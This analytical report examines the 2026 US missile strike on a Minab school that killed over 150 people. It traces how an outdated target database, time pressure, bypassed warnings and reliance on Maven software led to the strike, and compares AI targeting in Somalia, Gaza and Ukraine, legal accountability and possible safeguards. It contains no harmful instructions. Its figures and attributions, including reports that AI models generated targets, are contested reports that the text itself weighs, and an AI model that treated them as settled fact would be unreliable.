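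It is also unclear how many of the targets the software proposed. Anthropic's Claude suggested roughly 1,000 on the first day, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. But Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* describes Claude as an add-on that helps Maven's other parts work together and does not directly recommend targets. If the military had struck the same 1,000 targets the software suggested, officers would have accepted practically every suggestion. More likely, people repeating the figures have confused the number suggested with the number struck.

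Planners also added hundreds of locations to the long-standing US target lists in the last few weeks before the war, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI*, which cites the *Washington Post*. The building in Minab seems to have been one of the old entries.

### How a school kept its military label

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood beside a base of the Revolutionary Guards' navy. Its building had been part of the base until a wall separated the two, in 2016 or earlier. The New York Times (2026) found that watchtowers near the building had disappeared and that the school had gained three public entrances, a sports field painted on asphalt, and blue and pink walls. UN investigators cited in The Times of Israel's *UN mission* said it had been a working school since 2016, with murals and signs that identified it as one.

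That much comes from images and other open evidence. Nearly everything known about the American side comes from unnamed officials describing an inquiry that the Pentagon has not published. Their accounts agree on several points, but they may all draw on that same inquiry, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

According to these officials, the Defense Intelligence Agency passed the building to Central Command with a code that marked it as a military target. Officers at Central Command used this data to create the strike coordinates. When the agency's data is old, intelligence officers are supposed to check it against newer imagery. In March, people briefed on the inquiry still didn't know why nobody had done so.

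One analyst had noticed the change and recorded it in 2019 in a digital intelligence tool not linked to the official target database, according to a *Los Angeles Times* report that The Decoder summarises. Analysts reviewed the building several more times, but nobody corrected the database entry. A US official told the Associated Press that the people who developed targets did not know the building was a school (Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026)).

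The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. An automated replacement is years behind schedule, and GAO pointed out long-standing problems with it in 2020. The no-strike list might have revealed the mistake, but Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's civilian-protection office until 2025, said it was well known there that the list was also out of date.

Officials told Bloomberg that the White House ordered an overwhelming opening assault early in 2026, which shortened the time for finalising targets, according to Hindustan Times' account of Bloomberg's September report. They also said that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site of the Minab strike as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final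 Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

*CNN*'s sources, however, said that the databases did contain warnings that intelligence about possible Iranian targets was badly out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency" (Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). The warnings were part of the Pentagon's platform for developing targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

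### The morning of 28 February

It was a Saturday, a school day in Iran. Staff heard that bombs had begun falling on Tehran at around 9:40, and they phoned parents to collect their children. State media announced at 10:15 that all schools were closing. Some children were still waiting for their parents when the missiles hit, at around 10:45 according to the provincial governor (cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

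Officials told Bloomberg that two Tomahawk missiles hit the school. The Associated Press could not confirm the number but found from satellite images that the attack had struck at least five buildings in the compound. The UN mission concluded from the repeated hits that the school was "the intended point of impact", according to Truthout's *UN Inquiry Finds US Strike on Minab, Iran, That Killed 123 Children*. That finding rules out a stray missile, but whoever chose the aim point may still not have known the building was a school.

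An estimate of civilian harm would probably not have saved the children either, because staff estimate harm to people near a military target, and the database listed the school itself as the target.

The casualty counts differ:

| Who counted | Figure |
|---|---|
| Doctors in Minab, that evening | At least 108 bodies, probably an undercount |
| Iranian officials, March | At least 175 dead |
| Iranian state media | 168 dead in some reports, 168 children and 14 adults in others |
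| Airwars | 157 dead identified by name, and no more than 168 in total |
| UN mission | 157 dead |

Airwars, a British group that monitors civilian harm, has the best-documented count because it is based on the victims' names. It lists 157 dead, including 123 children, none older than 13, and 26 members of the school's staff. Reports that 168 children died probably mistake the total number of deaths for the number of children, which would also explain why some reports give a toll of about 180.

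### The unpublished inquiry

Some Pentagon staff reportedly knew within hours that the United States was responsible. Within a week, analysts had finished the first two stages of the usual damage assessment, which also indicated US responsibility. As of early July, nobody had ordered the third stage, a full review of the intelligence, typically done by the Defense Intelligence Agency. A US official told *CNN* that an independent inquiry had replaced the third stage and that the two could not run at the same time. One of *CNN*'s sources disputed this.

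An officer from outside Central Command reportedly submitted the inquiry's findings in April. In May Cooper said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In June President Trump said of the strike, "I don't think it was us." The findings were still unpublished in late October. By contrast, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details less than a month after a drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021.

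The delay matters for other commanders as well as for the families. *CNN*'s sources said that Central Command let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews, while others were still ordering strikes on Iran. A warning about the disconnected tool could have helped a commander who was about to approve a target from the same database.

A UN fact-finding mission published its own report on 17 September. It interviewed 73 people and studied satellite images, photographs and videos, but the United States did not answer its questions. The mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the strike was a war crime, which is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court would require. It concluded that the failure to update the database and verify the target "went beyond mere negligence", because the Americans knew of a substantial risk and struck anyway. The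 White House dismissed the UN body behind the mission, saying it had achieved nothing for human rights.

Part of the mission's account is hard to reconcile with the officials' version. The Americans had intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. A fresh tip about a person and an old database entry are different reasons for a strike. Both accounts could be true if someone received the tip and looked up the building in the database.

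Legal commentators criticised the mission's reasoning. Rona thought the mission could have made a more convincing case (*Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, 2026), and *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (Opinio Juris, 2026) criticised it more bluntly. In mid-November, lawyers were still using the available evidence to decide whether the strike broke the law (Amann and Dannenbaum, *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, 2026).

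### Human error, software or both

Officials told *The New York Times* in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which was probably human error. The newspaper cited the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, when the CIA identified the wrong building as a target and military planners assumed that the agency had checked it. So a staff can make this mistake without AI. But the officials were describing preliminary findings less than two weeks after the strike.

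Bloomberg's account suggests that some Central Command staff in 2026 assumed the software had checked the data, much as planners in 1999 assumed that an agency had. Palantir replied that it wasn't responsible for the data or for spotting flaws in it, and that nothing showed its software had failed.

After the strike, the company built tools that search the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies and reasons to disqualify it. This suggests that such a check was feasible, though it isn't an admission of fault. Some targeting experts told the *Los Angeles Times* that software could compare each target with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person.

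The Bloomberg and CNN accounts don't fit together neatly, and different ways of reconciling them place the blame differently. If the warnings about old data were on the screen, nobody needed Maven to flag it. If the warnings stayed in the target database and never appeared in Maven, the designers of the link between the two systems share the blame. If senior commanders saw the warnings and went ahead, while the staff below them never saw them, the failure was mainly one of command, and better software would only have added another warning that someone could bypass.

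Warnings about old data can also become useless if most of the targets on a list carry them, because officers can't use them to decide which targets to worry about. Still, commanders could have struck the targets with recent images first and held back the rest. The naval base was a fixed target, so a strike on it could have waited.

Defense One argues that Maven let the staff produce targets faster than people could verify them. That may be why nobody caught the error in February 2026, but it can't explain why the error was there, because analysts had reviewed the building in earlier years without time pressure. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, told the *Los Angeles Times* that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism and that by 2017 he could barely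 find people to do it.

Target vetting, an optional step in US doctrine, checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official said skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. It is unclear whether Central Command used it.

Both the data and the process probably failed. The wrong label is enough to explain why the building was a target, and the rush, the bypassed warnings and the misplaced trust in Maven explain why nobody removed it from the target list. Nobody has proven that Maven made the outcome worse than an older system with the same database would have. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. That is plausible but doesn't settle the question, since a person can approve a strike based on what the software shows.

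Some models in the Vals AI test marked this same school on satellite images, but the test did not establish that any of them contributed to the strike, as IBTimes UK notes. The Pentagon could resolve much of the uncertainty by publishing three facts: the date of the newest image that the approving officer could open, which warnings appeared on whose screen, and how long anyone spent on this target.

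### Maven in Somalia and Syria

Maven had been in use for eight years by then. In 2019 it was used in the raid in Syria that killed Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Most US surveillance was trained on his compound. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), which draws on Katrina Manson's book, reports that Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that the people watching had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack on it.

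The survivor, Barakat, told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

If his account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle. Someone then had to decide whether the people in it were a threat. An analyst who had found the vehicle unaided would have faced the same decision, but without Maven perhaps nobody would have noticed it.

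Shabibi's article, which Airwars published with the news site *The Intercept* in November 2026, is mainly about Somalia. Maven arrived at the country's Baledogle airbase in December 2017, and its developers trained it on thousands of hours of drone video from Somalia. One of the programme's managers told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars. Shabibi concludes that civilian harm increased after Maven's introduction and that there is no evidence the software reduced it.

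The second conclusion is much easier to support than the first. To show that Maven increased the harm, a researcher would have to compare strikes that used it with similar strikes that didn't. The Pentagon keeps the number of strikes Maven aided secret, so outsiders can compare only the years before and after Maven arrived.

President Trump also loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia in March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived. The United States carried out 48 strikes in Somalia during Barack Obama's eight years as president and 63 in 2019 alone, according to figures in Common Dreams. That is more than ten times Obama's yearly average. Even if each strike had been as dangerous to civilians as before, civilian deaths would have risen tenfold.

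The number of civilian deaths is also disputed. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that US actions have killed 91 to 167 civilians since 2007. In early 2020, US Africa Command acknowledged only two civilian casualties from hundreds of strikes and raids, according to The Intercept (2020). A count of two is too small to show whether Maven, or anything else, affected civilian casualties.

Those two were a woman and a child killed in a strike near the town of El Buur in April 2018. Africa Command first said the strike had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians, and corrected this a year later (The Intercept (2019)). A Pentagon investigation later found that the force had followed its standard procedures (The Intercept (2023)). The strike took place four months after Maven reached Somalia, but the timing doesn't show that anyone used Maven for it.

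A better test would compare strikes per year and deaths per strike in Somalia with those in a country where the rules loosened at about the same time but Maven arrived later. If deaths per strike rose in Somalia but not in the other country, the case against the software would be much stronger.

### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Israel's army has used at least two systems to propose targets in Gaza. Gospel recommends buildings and other structures, and Lavender marks people. Most of what the public knows about how officers used them comes from the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, who wrote about both for *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*.

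Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the army, told the news site Ynet in 2023 that Israel used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza. During the 2021 war, he said, the new system helped to find 100 a day. That rate would be more than 700 times higher. Part of the increase must come from the war, because a force collects far more intelligence while fighting and has more reason to look for targets.

Abraham's April 2024 article on Lavender is based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the system scored residents of Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and that early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people. The army checked a sample and found the system right about 90 percent of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people would have been on it by mistake.

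One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was a man. This check would catch only mistakes about the target's sex, so it would miss a man wrongly identified because he shared a name with a fighter or used a phone that a fighter once owned. Two of the officers also said that in the first weeks the army allowed strikes to kill 15 or 20 civilians for each junior fighter.

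The army denied much of this. It said it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict who is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must independently check each target against the law and the army's own rules. Kahn and colleagues also doubt the early reports of such short reviews.

The two versions differ partly in wording, since a database that combines intelligence on a person and ranks the result can work like a target list whatever the army calls it. The more serious disagreement is over what the analysts did. The agreement of six insiders on the main points is substantial evidence, though they may have served in the same few units. A written rule requiring an independent check doesn't show that tired officers carried it out. The army's logs could show how long each file stayed open.

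Even if Abraham's article is entirely accurate, commanders, not Lavender, decided that 20 civilian deaths were acceptable. Commanders also chose to bomb junior fighters in their homes, where their families were. According to Abraham's sources, the army had previously targeted only senior figures this way, and officers had spent much longer on each one. Software let commanders apply a permissive rule to thousands of people instead of dozens.

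### Delta in Ukraine

Delta is an online map that Ukrainian volunteers and the defence ministry developed after Russia first invaded in 2014. The government formally adopted it in February 2023. It combines reports from drones, satellites, radars and people on the ground, and soldiers open it on a phone, tablet or laptop.

Suppose a drone crew spots a Russian howitzer and marks it on the map. A battery from another brigade, ten kilometres away, can see the mark at once. Without the map, the crew's report might have to go up through one brigade and down through the other, by which time the howitzer has moved. The units also no longer need to be near each other to share what they know, so they can stay far apart, which makes them harder to hit.

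In public descriptions of Ukrainian command posts, an officer usually watches live drone video and assigns the target to a gun or drone crew. The officer can therefore often see the target when deciding whether to strike it, which the people who approved the Minab strike apparently could not. Targets are also easier to identify at Ukraine's front than in a town in a country that isn't yet at war, because many civilians have fled and most vehicles near the front are military.

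Ukrainian drone developers have their own reasons to keep people involved. One developer, Matviyuk, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. A pilot who knows where troops tend to hide can look for them under the trees.

Delta's effect on the results is much harder to measure. Ukrainian troops also gained drones, satellite internet and experience during the same years, and the Hedgehog exercise in Estonia could not isolate Delta's effect either. Ukraine has not published a count of wrong strikes, which would show how well its officers judge what they see. A shared map is also risky because a stolen phone or password could show the enemy where Ukrainian units are. In December 2022 Ukraine's cyber-security agency warned that attackers were sending Delta's users fake messages to infect their computers.

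### Software, tempo, rules and staffing

In most of these wars, several things changed together, so a simple comparison of before and after can blame the wrong one. An invented example shows how. A headquarters strikes 100 targets a day. Two percent of the proposals are wrong, and reviewers miss half of the wrong ones, so there is one mistaken strike a day. Then three things change in the same month:

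| Change | Who decides it | Mistaken strikes a day |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | 1 |
| Five times as many targets | Political leaders and commanders | 5 |
| New software halves the share of wrong proposals | Developers and buyers | 2.5 |
| Fewer reviewers, who miss 80 percent of errors | Whoever sets staffing | 4 |

The software was the only change that helped, but an outsider who saw mistakes quadruple after it arrived might well blame it. If the headquarters could never have handled 500 targets a day without the software, the developers can't claim credit for the improvement without acknowledging that they also made the higher pace possible, even though someone else chose that pace.

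In Iran, the White House ordered an overwhelming first day of strikes. Early in the war, Defense Secretary Hegseth said that the United States would dispense with "stupid rules of engagement", according to Common Dreams' *UN Experts Say US War Crimes Likely in Iran School, Sports Complex*. The Pentagon had also cut its civilian-protection office by about 90 percent, though NPR (2026) cautioned that nobody could call the Minab strike a direct result of the cut. None of these decisions required AI. A commander with Maven could have spread the same 1,000 targets over three days, leaving time to look at a recent photograph of each building.

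## Who answers for a strike that software helped to choose

A commander who could have looked at a recent photograph before a strike but didn't has made a choice that the law of war covers. Software has no legal duties. Pentagon strategy documents leave responsibility for decisions with military leaders, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, so the question is which of the people involved must answer for what.

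### Duties that stay with people

Three duties apply to every strike, whoever or whatever proposed it:

- Distinction. Forces may attack only military objectives. The test in Additional Protocol I refers to "the circumstances ruling at the time", so a former barracks counts as whatever it is today.
- Proportionality. The commander must refuse a strike if the civilian harm to be expected is excessive compared with the military advantage.
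- Precautions. Those who plan or approve an attack must do "everything feasible" to verify the target, choose means that reduce the harm to civilians, and call the attack off if the target turns out to be civilian.

Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* notes that lawyers widely regard these rules as customary law, which also binds countries outside the protocol, such as the United States.

What counts as "feasible" depends on the target. If a launcher will leave in 40 minutes, one look with a second sensor may be all that is feasible. But if the target is a permanent building that satellites photograph regularly, it is hard to see how years-old data could satisfy the rule, according to Just Security.

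It is harder to judge which precautions are feasible when the attacker caused the shortage of time. A headquarters that decides to hit 1,000 targets in a day has little time for each one, but it chose the number. If its own schedule were an excuse, it could reduce its duties by planning a faster campaign. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, fear that this could happen gradually, as a high tempo becomes normal and people start to judge "reasonable" precautions by it. Software could also raise the standard. If a program can compare 1,000 targets with current public maps in minutes, a staff can no longer claim that the comparison was impractical.

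### Individual guilt and state responsibility

| | Who answers | What someone must prove | After an honest error from bad data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal liability for one's own orders | The person who ordered the strike | Intent to attack civilians or civilian objects | Usually no crime |
| Command responsibility | A commander whose subordinates committed a crime | The crime, and that the commander knew or should have known and failed to act | No crime by subordinates, so no liability for one |
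| State responsibility | The country | That its forces broke an international obligation | Possible breach, and a duty to investigate |

Suppose an analyst correctly lists a building as a military garage in 2015, and the building becomes a clinic in 2020. A second analyst records the change in a system that the targeting staff can't open. An officer copies the old entry and a commander approves the strike. None of the four meant to attack a clinic, and each can blame someone else. But all four work for the same state, which is responsible for what its forces do and fail to do.

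Lawyers disagree about how much a person must have known for a mistake to become a war crime. Just Security argues that under the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, even gross negligence isn't enough. Recklessness, which falls between negligence and intent, means knowing about a serious risk and going ahead anyway. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as sufficient in the case of Stanislav Galić, a general who commanded the siege of Sarajevo. The disagreement over recklessness probably explains part of the argument over the UN mission's finding on Minab, since the mission said the Americans had known of a substantial risk. The International Criminal Court is unlikely to settle the matter, because neither the United States nor Iran has joined it.

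According to Just Security, command responsibility requires that a commander knew of the violation or consciously disregarded clear information about it. The Rome Statute uses that wording for civilian superiors, while a military commander can be liable if he "should have known". Even this stricter standard does little to make a commander liable here, because a subordinate must still have committed a crime.

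US military law offers a more realistic route. Dereliction of duty, under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, can be negligent, so a prosecutor needn't prove that anyone intended to hit a school. But the prosecutor must still identify a person who had a duty, should have known about it and failed to carry it out. The article covers only people in uniform, so it would not apply to a civilian analyst who left an entry uncorrected.

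Whether the state is legally responsible depends on how one reads the rule of distinction. On one reading, striking a school breaks the rule whatever the officers believed. The United States, however, treats an attack as lawful if the attacker reasonably believed, in good faith, that the target was military. Crootof (2026) points out in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* that a state that has committed no wrongful act has no legal responsibility, which leaves a loophole for accidents.

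Two obligations narrow the loophole. Failing to verify a target is a breach in its own right, so a state can be responsible for poor checking even if no officer committed a crime. A credible allegation is also enough to require an investigation, according to Just Security. A government may therefore have to explain a strike before anyone knows whether it owes compensation.

### Whether AI creates a responsibility gap

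In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that a machine that learns can behave in ways neither its maker nor its user could predict, so neither has enough control to deserve blame. He called this a responsibility gap. Robert Sparrow applied the idea to autonomous weapons in 2007. He argued that the programmer may have warned of the system's limits, the commander could not foresee what it would do, and punishing a machine makes no sense.

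With decision support, a person approves each strike but may know so little that the gap remains. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who takes the blame for a system they barely control, and an officer with 18 seconds per target could easily become one. Woodcock and Dorsey claim less than Matthias. They accept that legal responsibility remains, but argue that AI systems spread information along so many hidden paths that investigators struggle to work out who knew what.

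Crootof argues that blaming AI distracts from the institution that decided how to use it. A military chooses which data to feed into the software, how many targets to strike in a day and how many people check them. It can answer for those choices even when nobody can explain a particular output.

The reported facts about Minab support both sides to some extent, but Crootof's more. The knowledge that the building was a school was separated from the authority to strike it, as Woodcock and Dorsey's argument would predict. But a disconnected tool and a badly maintained database can cause that separation without any AI. In a Sky documentary that Woodcock and Dorsey cite, a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst said that the agency's rules required a fresh review of developed targets every three to five years. He said that analysts repeatedly warned that files had gone years without one, and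 that the leadership considered this acceptable. This is only one person's account, but if it is right, identifiable people knew the data was going out of date and accepted it. Other identifiable people set the pace of the first day.

A true gap in responsibility would require an error that nobody could reasonably have anticipated, such as a model mislabelling clinics after a routine update. Even then, whoever chose to install the update during a war without testing it could be held responsible for that decision.

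Crootof's reply is weakest on enforcement. More than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth in March whether AI had identified the school as a target and whether a person had verified it, according to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026). More than seven months later, the Pentagon had still not published its findings. Military contractors are generally protected from product-liability claims, and Crootof notes that neither international nor US law gives victims of an accidental strike a remedy. She proposes compensating them without requiring proof of a crime, which would also give the institution a financial reason to prevent such strikes.

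### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons is deliberately flexible about what counts as "appropriate levels of human judgment". In a 2018 paper for UN talks, the US government said that the right level varies with the weapon, the task and the setting, and that judgement need not mean manual control. A crew running a Patriot battery in automatic mode could therefore comply by deciding when the battery may fire by itself and at which targets.

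The directive also requires realistic testing and controls that trained operators can readily understand. Senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. These rules are useful for weapons, but a targeting program can cause a wrong strike without being part of a weapon. The missiles at Minab could have met every requirement in the directive, because a Tomahawk works correctly when it hits the coordinates its operators entered, even if those coordinates are a school's.

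The review the White House ordered in 2026 will do little for decision support if it only changes the definition of autonomy. An update that covered Maven would have to state what evidence an approver must be able to open and who may shorten the time allowed for opening it. Congress could set such rules itself. *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) reported in July that senators were taking steps to restrict military AI, but it described important gaps in the protection of civilians.

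### International talks

Like the directive, any agreement from the main UN talks would mostly leave out software that proposes targets for a person to approve. A group of government experts has met since 2017 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to discuss lethal autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets. Its latest mandate was to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to the convention's review conference in 2026. The group works by consensus, so a single country can block a text.

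The US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, from 2023, covers decision support. The more than 50 countries that have endorsed it say they will train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and to reduce automation bias. But the declaration isn't legally binding, and it doesn't require countries to report how much training their officers receive.

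### Fewer people to protect civilians

The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence opened in 2023 to analyse civilian harm and train commands to prevent it. It had 40 staff in January 2025 and nine by the end of that year, according to an unreleased Pentagon report described in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026). That is a 78 percent cut, and reports of about 90 percent may refer to the wider programme, for which the Pentagon had hired about 166 people by Crootof's count.

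Before the cuts, the centre had given basic training to 212 people from combatant commands and other agencies. Officials told Turse that the remaining staff may not investigate major incidents such as Minab. The centre also scrapped a database of civilian-harm records and began developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. An assistant might help nine people read more reports, but without the database they will find it harder to see whether the same mistake keeps happening.

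Federal law requires the Pentagon to operate the centre. Wes Bryant, who used to run its harm assessments, believes the department keeps it open mainly so it can say it follows the law. He lost his job in the cuts, so he isn't a neutral witness, but the Pentagon's inspector general found related problems in May 2026. According to Oliverio, the review described staff losses, the end of funding for a data platform and a senior steering committee that had stopped meeting. At the September hearing, Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA said the military now has limited ability to tell whether AI contributes to wrongful strikes.

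### GAO's findings on responsible AI

The Pentagon's responsible-AI staff work on a different problem, which is whether systems are tested, monitored and understood by their users. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (14 October 2026) reports that the department presents responsible AI as a way to speed up adoption, because people use tools they trust. In 2022 the department listed 64 efforts to put its principles into practice. By April 2026 it had not completed 29 of them, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

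In February, seven of the ten posts in the division in charge were still empty, leaving three people to cover the department's 378 uses of AI. Many of those uses have nothing to do with strikes, and the services are supposed to do most of the detailed work themselves. But the council where the services share problems didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that closer collaboration could have eased difficulties they faced in those months. The council still has no charter setting out its duties or how often it meets.

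GAO also surveyed officials working on ten AI projects, including target recognition. Six had identified risks in operational use, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects out of 378 are too few to represent the department, and some were at an early stage. Finding a risk is a good sign if someone acts on it. The uncertainty about monitoring is more worrying because accuracy can drop in the field, as Maven's did in snow.

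GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on staffing. The Pentagon agreed to both but had done neither by 22 October, only eight days later. Its AI office told the auditors it was unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation, which is a stronger reason to doubt that the Pentagon will follow through. That office used to report directly to the deputy secretary but has reported to the under secretary for research since August 2025. An earlier GAO recommendation, to set a timeline for identifying the department's AI workforce, was still open in September 2025.

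In a January speech, Hegseth argued that military AI is a race and that moving too slowly is riskier for the country than "imperfect alignment". He may be right about buying software, since a late delivery can leave troops with worse tools than the enemy's. The argument is much weaker for strikes on fixed targets.

### Safeguards and their costs

An expiry date on target data deals with entries that were correct when made but have since become wrong. Suppose again that one site in a hundred changes to civilian use each year. If analysts renew every entry once in four years, the average entry is two years old and about 20 in every 1,000 are wrong. If they also checked each target against an image taken within a month of the strike, about one in 1,000 would be wrong. Expiry dates help, but they don't replace this final look. Renewing 200,000 entries every four years, at an hour each, would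 also take about 31 full-time analysts.

Officers will object that an expiry rule could remove thousands of valid targets on the first day of a war, because most old bunkers are still bunkers. Commanders could keep the power to override an expiry date if they do so under their own names, one target at a time, and give a reason. At Minab, commanders reportedly bypassed the warnings about old data, so another warning that anyone can dismiss would probably have changed little.

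An independent second review catches what the first reviewer missed only if the second reviewer has different evidence. Just Security observes that a military lawyer working from the same outdated file would not have found the error at Minab. Giving 1,000 fixed targets a ten-minute second look at a new image would take 167 hours of work, which 21 people could do in one eight-hour shift. The risk that a target will move before the second look is a good reason to exempt launchers in open desert, but not buildings.

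Showing the sources behind a target recommendation helps counter false confidence in it. Reading the date of the newest image and the list of original sensors takes perhaps 20 seconds per target, or more than five hours for 1,000 targets. That is a reasonable use of staff time when the targets are fixed.

Logs of what the approver saw, and for how long, would give investigators facts instead of guesses, though they wouldn't have saved anyone at Minab. The logs should also name the model. Woodcock and Dorsey cite reports that xAI's language model Grok generated 2,000 of the roughly 5,000 targets struck in the first 96 hours. Other accounts give the leading role to Claude, and a log could show which is right. Automatic logging doesn't delay a strike, and it protects an officer whose screen never showed the warning. But officers may fear that prosecutors will use the records against them, and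 some might keep a file open for ten minutes while doing something else, to appear to have reviewed it.

Headquarters can use rejection rates to detect weaker checking by comparing them at different workloads. If reviewers reject 6 percent of proposals when they handle ten an hour but 1 percent when they handle 60, and the proposals are of similar quality, hurried reviewers are letting through targets that they would otherwise stop. Counting rejections takes none of the reviewers' time. Planting known errors among the proposals is a more reliable test, but it does take their time, and a commander will reasonably want to leave it to exercises and quieter days rather than do it during a battle. Nobody should set a quota for rejections, because reviewers would meet it by rejecting good targets.

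No one can carry out these checks under a deadline that leaves no time for them, so someone needs authority to slow the pace of strikes. Suppose a command can verify 400 targets a day and receives an order to strike 1,000 on the first day. Its commander could strike the 400 most important targets and report that verifying the other 600 will take another day and a half. If his superiors still insist on striking all 1,000 that day, they have made that choice in writing and can answer for it.

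The most serious military objection to this safeguard is that an enemy can use a pause to fire missiles, move commanders or repair radars, and a slower first day could get the attacker's own pilots killed. Cory Simpson, a former legal adviser to US special operations forces, told Lyngaas that AI is greatly increasing the speed at which commanders have to decide. The objection is strong for air defences and launchers but weaker for the remaining targets. Treating all 1,000 as equally urgent ignores this difference.

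Slower checking may also help militarily, because a missile that hits a school by mistake can't be used against an enemy launcher. A study of more than 2,000 incidents, cited by Crootof, found that misidentification caused half of all civilian-harm incidents in Afghanistan. As special operations missions there harmed civilians less often, they also succeeded more often. However, better intelligence could explain both trends, and raids in Afghanistan differ greatly from the first night of an air war.
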